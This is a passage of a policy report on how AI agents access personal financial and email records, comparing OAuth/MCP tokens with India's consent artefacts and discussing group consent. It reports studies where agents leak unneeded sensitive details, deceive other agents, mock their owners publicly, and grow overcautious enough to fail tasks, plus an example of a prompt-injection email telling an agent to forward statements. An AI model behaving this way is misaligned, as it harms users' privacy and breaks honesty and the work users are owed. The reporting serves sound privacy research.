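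iSPIRT's complaint about closed systems also applies to its own code for now. The Covid demo runs its clean room only on Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft provides the servers, the vault and the service that checks the attestation. The guide says that support for other clouds will follow.

iSPIRT's reply doesn't address the independent review that the older schemes provide. In Finland, for example, a public authority decides whether to grant each request to use health data. In the published design for India, the provider and the developer agree on the purpose between themselves. The software checks that the training run matches their contract, but nobody independent has to consider whether the model is worth building or whom it might harm. A bank and a lender could therefore train the desperate-borrower model with a small ε, valid signatures and a complete audit trail.

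## How AI agents get access to personal records, and what could limit it

A clean room lets a company train a model on bank statements that its staff never read. An AI agent usually can't work that way, because it has to read the records to do its job. To find the shopkeeper a cheaper loan, it needs her statements and probably some of her email.

Companies already offer this to ordinary customers. ChatGPT and Claude can both read linked bank accounts, with different privacy settings (Chen, *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a case similar to the shopkeeper's, in which a customer asks a company's AI agent about refinancing a loan and the agent asks, during the conversation, for permission to connect her bank account.

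### From the login to the key

Most of these connections use OAuth, an open standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password. Agents increasingly use it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to outside services. Services that support MCP run an MCP server, a program that offers their data and functions in a standard form. The Indian stockbroker Zerodha launched one in 2025 that lets customers connect an AI assistant to their portfolios.

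The current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026. If the shopkeeper's bank ran an MCP server, the connection would work like this:

1. Her agent asks the server for her statements without a token. The server refuses, and its reply names the permission the agent needs and where to find the bank's login service.
2. The agent's software identifies itself to the login service, usually by giving a web address that lists the agent's name and other details.
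3. The software generates a random secret and opens the bank's login page in her browser. The request contains the permission it wants, the address of the server it wants to use, and a hash of the secret.
4. She logs in on the bank's own page and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
5. The bank sends a short-lived code back through her browser. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, and must present the secret to do so. A thief who copied the code from her browser would have only the hash, which doesn't reveal the secret.
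6. The software attaches the access token to every request. The server must check that the login service issued the token for that server and not for some other one.

The permission in the first step is called a scope. Each service defines its own scopes, so some are much broader than others. Google's read-only scope for Gmail covers every message in the mailbox, with no way to limit it to one sender or one year. In the United States, certified health record systems have to let patients connect apps through a standard based on OAuth. Scopes in that standard can name a type of record, such as laboratory results. US health privacy law generally stops covering the records once they reach an app the patient chose.

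The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit the damage if someone steals one. Google's last about an hour, so an agent that works overnight usually also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A Google refresh token can work until the user cancels it or the app leaves it unused for six months. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, thinks agents may make such long-lived access more common, because they can keep working long after the user's last interaction.

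If the agent later needs more access, the server refuses its request and identifies the missing scope, and the agent's software should then ask the user to approve it. This approval request should also include all the scopes the agent asked for before, so permissions build up during a task, and nothing in this process removes those the agent no longer needs. A loan search could start with permission to read statements and end with a single token that can both read them and submit applications.

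One known attack lets a program use a permission that the user gave to a different program. Suppose an intermediary connects many agents to people's mailboxes under one identity. Once the shopkeeper has approved the intermediary, her mail provider may skip the approval screen next time. An attacker who registers a program with the intermediary and gets her to click a link can then gain access without her approving anything. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* require the intermediary to keep a list of the programs each user has approved and to show its own consent page, which names the program, the permissions, and the address that will receive the token.

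These rules help only where services follow them. MCP makes authorization optional, and a study cited on veridicuscan.app, a security vendor's site, found insecure authorization in 46.4% of 6,137 real servers. Employers can also remove the approval screen. According to *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's blog post on rohitraj.tech, a June 2026 extension lets an employer's login system grant access to every approved server when an employee signs in.

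### A token compared with a consent artefact

An access token and an Account Aggregator's consent artefact both specify who may read which records and for how long, though the artefact is more detailed. A service can refuse a request that exceeds these limits.

| What it limits | Consent artefact | MCP access token |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Names the company | Issued to one registered program |
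| Source | Names the bank and the accounts | Names the server; the accounts depend on the scope |
| Kind of record | A standard list of data types | Whatever scopes the service defines |
| Level of detail, filter and date range | Standard fields | Only if the service builds them into a scope |
| How often | A stated frequency | No standard field |
| Expiry | A date that the customer approves | Set by the login service, and a refresh token can extend access |
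| Actions | Reading only | Can include writing, sending or paying |
| Purpose | A code and a sentence | None |
| How long the recipient may use the data | A stated period | None |

The most important difference is that the token doesn't include the agent's purpose, even if the login page explains it to the customer. A bank that receives a valid token knows that the agent may read statements, but not whether it is comparing loans, planning a budget or collecting training data. An aggregator can't enforce a purpose after delivery either, but the purpose code lets it apply Sahamati's limits and provides signed evidence of the lender's promise.

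Services that issue tokens usually put such promises in their contracts with developers. Google's policy, for example, forbids developers from training general AI models on data from Gmail and its other Workspace services. The shopkeeper isn't a party to that contract, so she depends on Google to notice a breach and act on it.

An OAuth request could include a purpose by using Rich Authorization Requests, an extension published in 2023. The extension replaces the short scope with a structured record whose fields each service defines. A bank could copy the fields of the consent artefact into this record, including purpose and data life. MCP's authorization rules don't include the extension in their list of standards.

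### A loan search with two agents

Suppose that on 4 October 2027 the shopkeeper connects her agent to her bank and her mailbox and asks it to find a cheaper loan. The agent reads a year of statements, searches her mail for the word "loan" and opens 40 messages. In one of them she tells a supplier that she will pay late because of an operation. The agent's summary lists her average monthly sales, her lowest balance, the rate on her current loan, and that illness reduced her income in July.

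The agent saves the summary in its memory and sends it to a loan comparison company's agent, which enters the figures in four lenders' application forms. On Wednesday the shopkeeper changes her mind and disconnects her agent from the bank and the mailbox.

Under MCP's rules, an agent's software may send a token only to the server it was meant for, and a server that needs data from another service must get its own token. These sensible security rules kept the token from the comparison company, but they made little difference here because the company could get what it wanted from the summary.

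| Where her data is | What disconnecting the agent does |
|---|---|
| The bank and the mailbox | Stops new reads, immediately or when the access token expires |
| Her conversation with the agent | Nothing, until she deletes the conversation |
| The agent's memory | Nothing, until she clears it |
| The agent company's logs | Nothing |
| The comparison agent | Nothing |
| The four lenders | Nothing |

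When a user disconnects an agent, it may not lose access immediately, because many servers accept any token with a valid signature without checking whether the user has cancelled it. If her agent renewed a one-hour token at 9:50 and she disconnected it at 10:05, it could keep reading her records until 10:50, when the token would expire and the agent could not get another. An Account Aggregator avoids this delay by checking every fetch against its own record of the consent.

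Real products can also keep data after a user deletes a file or disconnects an account. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT keeps a tax estimate after a user deletes the uploaded tax document, and she has to delete the related conversation separately. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts* reports that OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete information from its servers after a user disconnects an account. Users can manually clear "financial memories", such as savings goals and upcoming bills. A separate opt-in setting lets OpenAI train its models on financial conversations.

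Indian law may not reach every copy either. If the agent's company is a data fiduciary, the shopkeeper's withdrawal binds it and its processors. But the comparison company probably decides for itself how to use the summary, which would make it a separate data fiduciary, and the Act doesn't require the agent's company to tell it about the withdrawal. The GDPR gives more protection because a company that erases someone's data must also inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In India, the shopkeeper would have to ask her agent's company who received the data and then contact each recipient herself.

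Even a regulator could find it hard to work out what an agent did with personal data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. The experts pointed out that one task may involve a model, a memory store, plug-ins and sub-agents from different companies, and each company may control only some of the logs. Logs detailed enough to show who did what may also contain the intimate details they are meant to protect. One partial solution is to record that the agent sent "monthly sales" to the comparison company without recording the amount.

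### How much agents disclose

The shopkeeper's agent did not need to mention her illness, because a comparison service can rank loans without it. Researchers have found similar unnecessary disclosures in many tests where nobody was attacking the agent.

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests that contained personal details, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of calls to outside tools included at least one sensitive detail the tool didn't need. When a user asked for help emailing a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks". Explicit privacy instructions cut the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. All three models are now old, and 20 requests is a small sample.

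Newer models behave the same way. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) tested four current Chinese models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and health care. They marked each piece of information as something the agent could send, should ask the user about first, or should withhold. They compared agents with no protection, with a privacy instruction, and with an automatic check on each tool call before it was sent.

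| Setup | Information sent without permission (standard tasks) | Same, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed (standard) | Same, high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| Automatic check | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The privacy instruction worked much better than it did for Li and Xu, but it made the agents so cautious that they failed a quarter or more of the tasks. The figures for the automatic check assume that the user approves everything the task needs. If the user says no to every question, the agents still complete about 93% of tasks.

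Free-text fields seem to cause much of the trouble. A "notes" box accepts any text, so an agent can add a medical detail without causing an error. Shayesteh and Wilson, cited by Fu and Fu, examined 2,344 descriptions of tools for OpenAI's custom chatbots and found at least one such field in 36.9% of them.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, measured this across longer workflows. For each of 2,150 cases, they marked which private facts each tool needed. In the shopkeeper's case, the lender's form needs her phone number, but the comparison agent doesn't. The researchers then ran nine agents on simulated business systems and compared what each system received with what it needed. On the 1,150 invented workflows, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing tasks. But they disclosed 51% of the facts that support tickets didn't need, and 35% of those that handoffs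 to another team didn't need.

The shopkeeper's summary is also a handoff from one agent to another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied messages between agents, using five older models and 1,000 scenarios in health, finance, law and business. One agent coordinated the work and others carried it out. In 68.8% of runs, messages between the agents contained sensitive data that the task didn't need, compared with 27.2% for the final answer to the user. A user who checked only the answer would have missed most of the disclosures. The study counts data that stays inside one company's system, so it measures exposure more than harm. In the shopkeeper's case, though, the message goes to another company.

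Agents also disclose information under pressure from other agents. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that had to agree on a plan had a private preference not to work with a particular colleague. Without confidentiality instructions, 71% of them revealed it. The figure fell to 29% with moderate instructions and 1% with strong ones, but the agents then deceived the others more often. Many reasoned correctly at first about what to keep private, then revealed it when a deadline approached or another agent asked directly. A shopkeeper's agent would face the same choice between disclosing and lying if a lender's agent asked whether she had been ill this year.

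Outside the laboratory, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examined 44,588 public posts by 10,659 agents and found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed personal information about their owners. Nearly half of the revealing posts were negative or mocking about the owner, which suggests that the owners hadn't asked for them.

Commercial products also differ a good deal. *SPILLage* (2026) describes a test of three web agents on ten shopping requests that came with detailed personal backgrounds. Brave's agent and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas disclosed nothing irrelevant. Perplexity's Comet sometimes pasted large parts of the conversation into other companies' search boxes, including the user's medication and history of trauma. Ten requests are too few to establish how often this happens, but the other two agents' results show that an agent can shop without oversharing.

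### Checking each call before it leaves

Instructions alone either fail or make agents less useful, so several groups propose putting a separate program between the agent and the services it uses.

In Fu and Fu's design, the program checks where each piece of information came from, whether the task needs it, and whether this recipient should get it. It then follows fixed rules to send the information, ask the user, or remove it. For the shopkeeper, the program might send her monthly sales to the comparison agent, ask her whether to share the rate on her current loan, and remove any mention of the illness.

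Li and Xu's program rewrites information instead of only blocking it. In one example, an agent asks a weather service about "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center" and gives its full address. They score each unnecessary detail by multiplying its sensitivity, from 1 to 4, by a factor for how far the user can trust the recipient. That factor is 1 for a company with no data protection contract. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. The program changes the location to "New York, NY", which is enough for a forecast, and the score falls to zero. Across 307 calls by three models, it reduced the total score by 81% to 92% without making any call invalid.

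The basic version of Li and Xu's program recognised only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and a slower version recognised 74%. Fu and Fu's program asks the user about roughly a fifth of the information, which could mean a lot of questions. It doesn't check memory or messages between agents, and it can't take back anything the agent has already sent. It also doesn't catch sensitive conclusions that an agent reaches by combining harmless results. Li and Xu cite a test, TOP-Bench, in which the average leakage rate for that kind of disclosure was 90%.

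Someone can also try to trick the agent through prompt injection, for example by sending the shopkeeper an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward her statements to a stranger. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, addresses this by planning the agent's steps from the user's request before reading any email. It also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in a message can't add a new recipient for the statements.

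If the agent's company runs the check, it is supervising itself. A consent manager would be more independent, but it must not be able to read personal data, and running the check requires reading everything the agent sends. The consent manager could instead hold the rules, such as "monthly totals only, for comparing loans", and software on the shopkeeper's own phone could apply them.

*A User-Centric, Privacy-Preserving, and Verifiable Ecosystem for Personal Data Management and Utilization* (Zafar, Namazi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes keeping the records in a personal vault. A company sends its calculation to the vault, which checks the owner's permissions, runs the calculation in protected hardware and returns only the result with a proof that nobody altered it. A lender could learn that the shopkeeper's average monthly sales exceeded 150,000 rupees without seeing any transactions.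 This would work well for a fixed lending rule but less well for an agent, which often has to look through the records before it can choose a calculation.

### Keys that can only get narrower

The comparison agent could also get its own limited key to the bank instead of a summary. In 2014, Google researchers described a kind of key called a macaroon that any holder can restrict further but nobody can widen.

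*H* is a hash that mixes a secret with a piece of text, and *k* is a secret that only the bank knows. The bank gives the shopkeeper's agent the text "read statements, customer 4821" and the value *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, that text). To pass on a narrower key, the agent computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "monthly totals only, until Friday") and gives the comparison agent both texts and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The comparison agent can't remove the restriction without *s*₀, and it can't run the hash backwards to find it. When the comparison agent sends a request, the bank recomputes both steps from *k* and checks that the result matches *s*₁.

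With this design, if the shopkeeper cancels the original permission, the bank also stops accepting any key derived from it. This works even if her agent's key has passed through five other companies, and the bank doesn't need to know who they are. Cancelling doesn't affect totals that the comparison company has already fetched, but those reveal much less than the summary, and the bank has a log of each fetch.

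Ordinary OAuth tokens can do something similar through token exchange, a 2020 standard that lets a program trade its token for a narrower one. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for her. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed building on OAuth with one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a third recording what the user delegated. The bank's log would then show that an agent acted for the shopkeeper, whereas if she shared her password, the agent's actions would be logged as hers.

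### Signed mandates for payments

Bonk (2026) reports in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* that OpenAI's new Wallet feature lets agents make purchases for the user, though OpenAI states that its Finances feature can't take financial actions.

Payment companies have developed a stronger form of permission than data services have. Under the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If the agent will make the purchase later, the buyer signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The seller and the payment company can check the buyer's signature. In October 2025, the Indian payments operator NPCI began a pilot with Razorpay and OpenAI in which customers set aside an amount for a merchant and ChatGPT can spend up to that amount.

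A similar mandate could cover the shopkeeper's loan, with a limit of 300,000 rupees, a rate of at most 14%, a term of a year and an expiry date of 31 October. The lender would check it before issuing the loan and could not later claim that the agent had agreed to 20%. In one respect the mandate would be better evidence than a consent artefact, because the shopkeeper would sign it herself, whereas the aggregator signs the artefact.

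Mandates work for payments because a seller who wants to be paid depends on the payment company, which can refuse to move the money if the signature is missing or the price is too high. Nobody can stop the comparison company from reusing the shopkeeper's summary in the same way, because the company already has it. A mandate could therefore stop an agent from committing her to a bad loan, but it would do little about the data the agent shared while looking for a loan.

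### Whether an agent can consent for its user

A busy shopkeeper might want her agent to handle the consent requests too, but neither India's Act nor MeitY's Rules mentions software that consents on someone's behalf.

Under the Act, a child's parents can consent for the child, and a lawful guardian can act for a person with a disability. An adult can also nominate someone to exercise her rights if she dies or becomes incapacitated. Otherwise the Act expects the data principal to give her own consent. A human with a power of attorney could perhaps consent for her under the general law of agency, but an AI agent doesn't qualify because the Indian Contract Act defines an agent as a person.

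There is a reasonable argument that an agent's approval counts as its user's own. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was sent by a system that she, or someone acting for her, programmed to operate automatically. On that view, the agent is a tool, like a browser that fills in a form. But the 2000 Act settles only who sent the message. The data protection Act also requires consent to be informed, and the shopkeeper hasn't read the notice herself if she left that to her agent. A company has to prove consent if the customer disputes it, so a lender that relied on an agent's approval would be taking a risk.

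How much risk would depend on what the agent did.

| What the agent does | Likely result under Indian law |
|---|---|
| Explains a request, and she reads the notice and approves it | Valid consent |
| Approves requests that match a detailed rule she set earlier | Uncertain |
| Approves whatever it judges useful | Probably not valid |
| Rejects a request | Effective, because silence isn't consent either |
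| Withdraws a consent | Probably effective |

It is unclear whether a rule set in advance counts as valid consent. Suppose a customer lets any regulated lender see twelve months of her bank statements, for comparing loans, until 31 October. The data, purpose and period are specific, but she agreed before any lender had sent her a notice and without knowing which lenders would ask. A rule that named four lenders, set after she had read their notices, would be much safer.

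Most AI companies could not receive her statements through an Account Aggregator, whoever approved the request, because they aren't registered with a financial regulator. But an agent that controls her phone could open the aggregator's app, read the one-time code from her text messages and approve a lender's request. The aggregator would then issue a properly signed consent artefact, which has no field to show whether a person or a program gave the approval. Aggregators could require a fingerprint, which an agent can't supply, for each approval.

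Another problem is that an AI company, unlike a consent manager, has no duty of loyalty to the customer just because its agent works for her. The company may even be one of those asking for her data, and its agent could then approve its request to keep her statements for longer or to train on them. The company couldn't easily solve this by registering as a consent manager, because a consent manager must be unable to read the data it handles, and her agent has to read it.

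The law is less strict about software that refuses data requests than about software that approves them. In California, a browser can send a signal called Global Privacy Control, and a business covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as the user's request to stop selling her data. Nobody has to prove that she read a notice first, since a mistaken refusal usually does her little harm and she can reverse it. An Indian consent manager could similarly let an agent reject requests and withdraw old consents, but leave every approval to the customer. It should still warn her before a withdrawal that could harm her, such as one that interrupts a loan application.

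## Data about other people, and decisions by groups

The email in which the shopkeeper told her supplier about her operation is in both their mailboxes. Suppose the supplier connects an agent to his mailbox and agrees to let the company behind it train on whatever the agent reads. The company's customer is the supplier, so nobody asks the shopkeeper for consent, and her consent manager receives no request to show her.

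*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, describes how people appear in other users' emails, calendars and shared documents. Note-taking assistants record everyone in a meeting, and wearable ones record bystanders. An agent with access to several of these sources can also combine scattered details about someone who has never used it.

### Why one person's consent may not be enough

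The argument against relying on one person's consent is that it can't settle whether a use of data is acceptable when the data also concerns other people, the use could affect them, the person consenting has no authority to decide for them, and they haven't agreed themselves. In practice, some of these conditions hold better than others.

| Step | Email thread | Joint bank account | Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
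| The data concerns others | Yes, everyone who wrote in it or whom it mentions | Yes, the other account holder | Yes, her relatives |
| The use could affect them | Depends on the use | Yes, a lender would see both people's spending | Yes, police could trace them |
| She can't decide for them | Yes | Only partly true | Disputed, because the genome is also hers |
| They haven't agreed | Usually true, and they are hard to ask | Easy to check, because the bank knows both holders | True, and nobody could ask them all |

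*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which examines a 2017 EU proposal that never became law, gives a simple version of the email case. Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages for marketing. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who has not agreed to this. The EU's data protection supervisor wanted the law to forbid processing based on users' consent if it harmed the rights of people like Carol.

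How much Carol loses depends on what the provider does with her email. She loses little if the supplier's agent reads it only to draft a reply, since she expected him to read it and perhaps to show it to an assistant. She loses more if the provider trains on it, because a company she has never dealt with then uses information about her operation for a purpose unrelated to their correspondence.

Requiring consent from everyone in a message thread would rule out most threads with many participants. If each person had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, everyone would agree in 59% of five-person threads (0.9^5) and 12% of twenty-person threads (0.9^20).

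The joint account is the weakest case for the argument. Many Indian couples have "either or survivor" accounts, which let either spouse withdraw money or get a statement alone. The shopkeeper's husband has therefore already given her some authority. But he gave it for everyday banking, and it is hard to argue that he also agreed to let a lender read his salary and pharmacy payments every month for five years.

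Australia's Consumer Data Right has a workable compromise for joint accounts. By default, either holder can share the account's data, but the bank must normally tell the other holder, who can turn sharing off. The bank may skip the notice if it could put someone at risk, for example a woman sorting out her finances before leaving a violent husband. India could copy this, although an Account Aggregator's consent artefact names only one customer and would have to be changed to include a second.

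Relatives have no such arrangement for genomic data. Consumer genetics companies ask one person for permission, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell, even though police now routinely search those profiles for suspects' distant relatives. In 2018 California police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer, through relatives who had put their DNA profiles on a genealogy site. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that year that a search of about 1.3 million profiles would find a third cousin or closer for about 60% of Americans of European descent, most of whom had never taken a test.

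Iceland has twice restricted a project because one person's data can reveal facts about relatives. In 2003 its Supreme Court let a young woman keep her dead father's medical records out of a national health database because someone could infer facts about her from them. In 2013 the country's data protection authority blocked the company deCODE from linking hospital records to the estimated genomes of about 280,000 people who had never agreed to take part. deCODE had based the estimates on relatives who had agreed.

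But giving every relative a veto would be just as bad, because a cousin could then stop a woman from finding out whether she carries a cancer mutation. The argument shows only that one person's consent isn't always enough.

It also misses some of the people affected. Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, describe three ways in which one person's privacy depends on others: through ties, similarities and differences. Emails are an example of ties. The software company's loan model is an example of similarity, because it uses the shopkeeper's statement to assess strangers who run similar shops. Her statement isn't data about those strangers, so they can't give or refuse consent to its use. Difference could work against someone who refuses, because a lender may take one shop's refusal as a bad sign if every other shop in the market shares its statements.

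### The Irish regulator and private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads EU-wide supervision of many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. On 4 December 2026 it dealt with a case very similar to the supplier's.

The Data Protection Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) reports that several companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private messages through agents and similar tools. The regulator raised the situation of people who write to someone with an agent, and who probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their messages. After what the Commission calls extensive engagement, the companies committed not to train on private communications. The Commission considers such training a serious intrusion on "users and non-users"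 and a breach of the GDPR.

The regulator's reading of the GDPR protected the correspondents without any action on their part, whether or not the mailbox owner had agreed. They received no notice, and most of them will never learn that anyone planned to use their messages. The rule also excludes users who would happily contribute their own messages, but it's hard to see how a company could separate those from the messages of everyone they write to.

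The protection is limited. The Commission named no companies and published no commitments, so outsiders can't check who promised what. It says it will take further action where necessary. The commitments cover only training, so they don't stop an agent from reading the shopkeeper's email, remembering it and repeating it to another company. The Commission requires full compliance with the GDPR before any training on health data and other sensitive categories, but only some of the companies have committed not to use such data at all.

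The Commission also reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, which helps someone with an account. The shopkeeper would have to know which of her correspondents use an agent, and who provides each agent, before she could opt out.

According to Telecompaper, the pledge applies in Europe, so it would not help her in India. Under the Indian Act she is the data principal for whatever the email reveals about her health, so from May 2027 the company would seem to need her consent as well as the supplier's, unless an exemption applied. The Act doesn't explain what a company should do when one message has several data principals and only some of them consent. India's Data Protection Board could take the Irish approach once it has members.

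### What the Canadian stroke registry lost

Leaving data out can also do harm. A well-known example is the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network, a database meant to improve the care of stroke patients. Research nurses at about 20 hospitals asked patients or their families for consent to include their records. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2004 that 6.9% of the patients who took part died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not.

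About half of the eligible stroke patients enrolled in the registry, and the death rate among all eligible patients was roughly 14%, twice the rate in the registry. Researchers supported the findings, according to Sunnybrook, the Toronto hospital where Tu worked, while privacy advocates were less favorable.

The registry asked for consent from the beginning, and participation rose from 39% in its first phase to just over 50% in its second, in 2002. iSPIRT, arguing against relying on consent alone, wrongly says that the network mandated consent in 2004 and that participation then collapsed. 2004 is the year of publication.

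Refusal wasn't the main problem either. Willison, Kapral and colleagues (2006), in *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry*, went back to the second phase to find out why patients were missing. The figures below are based on their percentages.

| What happened | Out of 100 eligible patients |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 50 |
| No nurse ever asked them | 30 |
| Refused | 12 |
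| Couldn't consent because of a communication or language difficulty | 8 |

Some of the 30 had died before a nurse could reach them, which in itself raises the death rate among the missing. Others had gone home or could not be reached after more than three attempts. A severe stroke can also take away a person's speech. A later study, *Selection bias in clinical stroke trials depending on ability to consent*, found that patients who could consent were younger, less ill and less likely to die than those who couldn't.

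Much of the loss came from how hospitals asked for consent. The share of patients whom nurses approached ranged from 41% at one hospital to 86% at another, and the refusal rate ranged from 5% to 75%. Where the emergency department helped, nurses approached about 80% of patients, compared with 67% elsewhere. Willison and colleagues also cite a survey of 91 British clinical databases, which found that those requiring consent were about as complete as those that didn't.

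Letting someone else consent for the patient also helps. In *Which factors influence the resort to surrogate consent in stroke trials*, surrogates consented for 58% of the 395 patients. Those patients had a median score of 12 on a standard scale of stroke severity, compared with 3 for patients who consented for themselves. Without surrogates, the study would have lost most of its serious cases.

A rule settled this matter too. Ontario's 2004 health privacy law allows certain named registries, including this one, to receive records without consent. Willison and colleagues warned that the risk of bias could become a "trump card" over privacy, and thought it much harder to justify waiving consent if a fair number of people refuse when asked.

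### How far the registry applies to AI training

Training a loan model is less urgent than treating a stroke. A consent manager can send a request to someone's phone and repeat it a month later, so most of the problems in the Canadian hospitals shouldn't occur. The bias could still arise if people who struggle to repay are less willing to share their records.

Suppose 10% of a bank's million past borrowers failed to repay. Half of those who repaid agree to let the software company train on their statements, but only a quarter of those who defaulted do. The training data then contains 450,000 good loans and 25,000 bad ones, a failure rate of 5.3%. A model trained on it would underestimate the risk of lending by about half.

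The bank could correct the average, since it knows how many of its loans failed. It would have much more trouble correcting for a type of borrower who is nearly absent from the data, such as a market trader who has no smartphone and so never saw the request. Withdrawals could skew the data further, because a borrower who has just defaulted has more reason to withdraw than one who has repaid. Each time the company retrained without the withdrawn statements, the data would understate defaults a little more.

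A large language model depends less on a complete sample. Its developer already chooses and filters the text, and a few million missing emails wouldn't make the model less accurate about how often people die of strokes. If most of a community refused consent, the model might serve them badly because it had too little text about them, but the developer could license more.

It also matters whom the dataset serves. The stroke registry existed to improve treatment for people who have strokes, including people who would have refused to join. The desperate-borrower model serves the lender, so although refusals would make it less accurate too, that is no reason to override them. The registry example supports training without individual consent where the people in the data, or others like them, will benefit, and someone has to decide when they will.

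### Letting a group decide

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving that decision to "consent assemblies", made up of members of the public chosen by lottery. The assemblies are modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland used before its votes on same-sex marriage and abortion.

A regulator or a company would submit a request that describes the data, the purpose and the likely effects. Organisers would pick a panel that matches the population in characteristics such as age and gender, and perhaps in attitudes to privacy. Ordinary citizens' assemblies usually have 30 to 200 members. The panel members would hear from the company and from independent experts, then discuss the request and accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions. At least 75% of them would have to support a recommendation.

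Kyi and colleagues work through an invented case in which a start-up wants to train an image generator on photos that people uploaded to several platforms years ago. The platforms can't trace everyone, and many photos show people who never had an account. The consent assembly therefore includes people who never used the platforms, and a separate one brings together women and racialised people. In the story, the assembly refuses, but nobody has yet held a real consent assembly.

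The design works well for people whom individual consent leaves out. Carol and the shopkeeper could each have someone like them on the panel. A panel could also weigh a loan model's effect on borrowers who aren't in the data, which no individual customer can do.

The 75% threshold may not be much of a safeguard. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which three-quarters of the proposals had the support of more than 90% of members. Those members were mostly voting on proposals they had shaped, so a company's request might meet more resistance. But the result suggests that people who deliberate together for days tend to end up agreeing, which could help a company that presents its case well. Kyi and colleagues recognise the risk of manipulation and want a neutral body, such as a regulator, to run the process.

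Legally, an assembly's decision doesn't count as any individual's consent. The GDPR requires consent to be specific to the person and the purpose, and Kyi and colleagues accept that an assembly may not meet this test. They suggest that the assembly could set a default that each person could change, or that lawmakers could make its decision a separate legal ground for processing data. A default that a person never acted on wouldn't count as consent under India's Act either. India's Parliament would have to change the law, and the assembly would then be making rules about data rather than giving consent.

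Each person could opt out of an assembly's decision. That would work for a platform's users, but someone who appears in another person's photo would have to find the photo first. If many people opted out, the bias that spoiled the stroke registry could return. Separate decisions for separate groups could also require additional sensitive data. If the general assembly accepted a use and the assembly of racialised people rejected it, the developer would have to know who belongs to which group before it could comply.

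### Trusts, cooperatives and data collaboratives

Other arrangements set up a standing body instead of a temporary panel. They differ mostly in whom that body answers to.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who chooses them | How a person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent assembly | A panel of the public | A lottery | An individual opt-out |
| Data trust | Trustees | Whoever sets up the trust, unless its terms give members a vote | As the trust's terms allow |
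| Data cooperative | Members, or a board they elect | The members | She resigns and withdraws her data |
| DEPA data collaborative | A company and the institutions that hold the data | The company's owners | She can't, because she was never a member |

In a data trust, people place their data, or their legal rights over it, under the control of trustees who must act in their interests. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people should be able to choose among many such trusts and move from one to another. A trustee would owe the shopkeeper a duty of loyalty, which data fiduciaries don't. But India's Act doesn't provide for a trustee who consents for a capable adult. A Mozilla Foundation report on India, written before the Act passed, took its examples from a crowdsourced data commons and from "quasi-data trusts", which suggests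 there were few full trusts to study.

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health records and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, is a useful comparison, although it isn't strictly a trust. It decides which researchers may use the data, and the volunteers don't vote on it. A volunteer can ask it to stop contacting her, to stop collecting new records as well, or to stop using her data altogether. If she chooses the last option, researchers must leave her out of future analyses, but finished ones stay as they are. Even a well-run scheme that people joined willingly therefore has the same limit on withdrawal as a trained model.

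A cooperative's members vote on how it is run. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data in an account and choose which research projects may use it. The shopkeeper could easily leave such a cooperative. But members still consent individually, so it would do no more than a consent manager for the people in her emails.

DEPA's designers have their own version, the data collaborative, which is also in the government's Handbook on AI training. iSPIRT makes a good case for bargaining as a group, since one person's record is worth almost nothing to a developer and she can't demand anything for it on her own.

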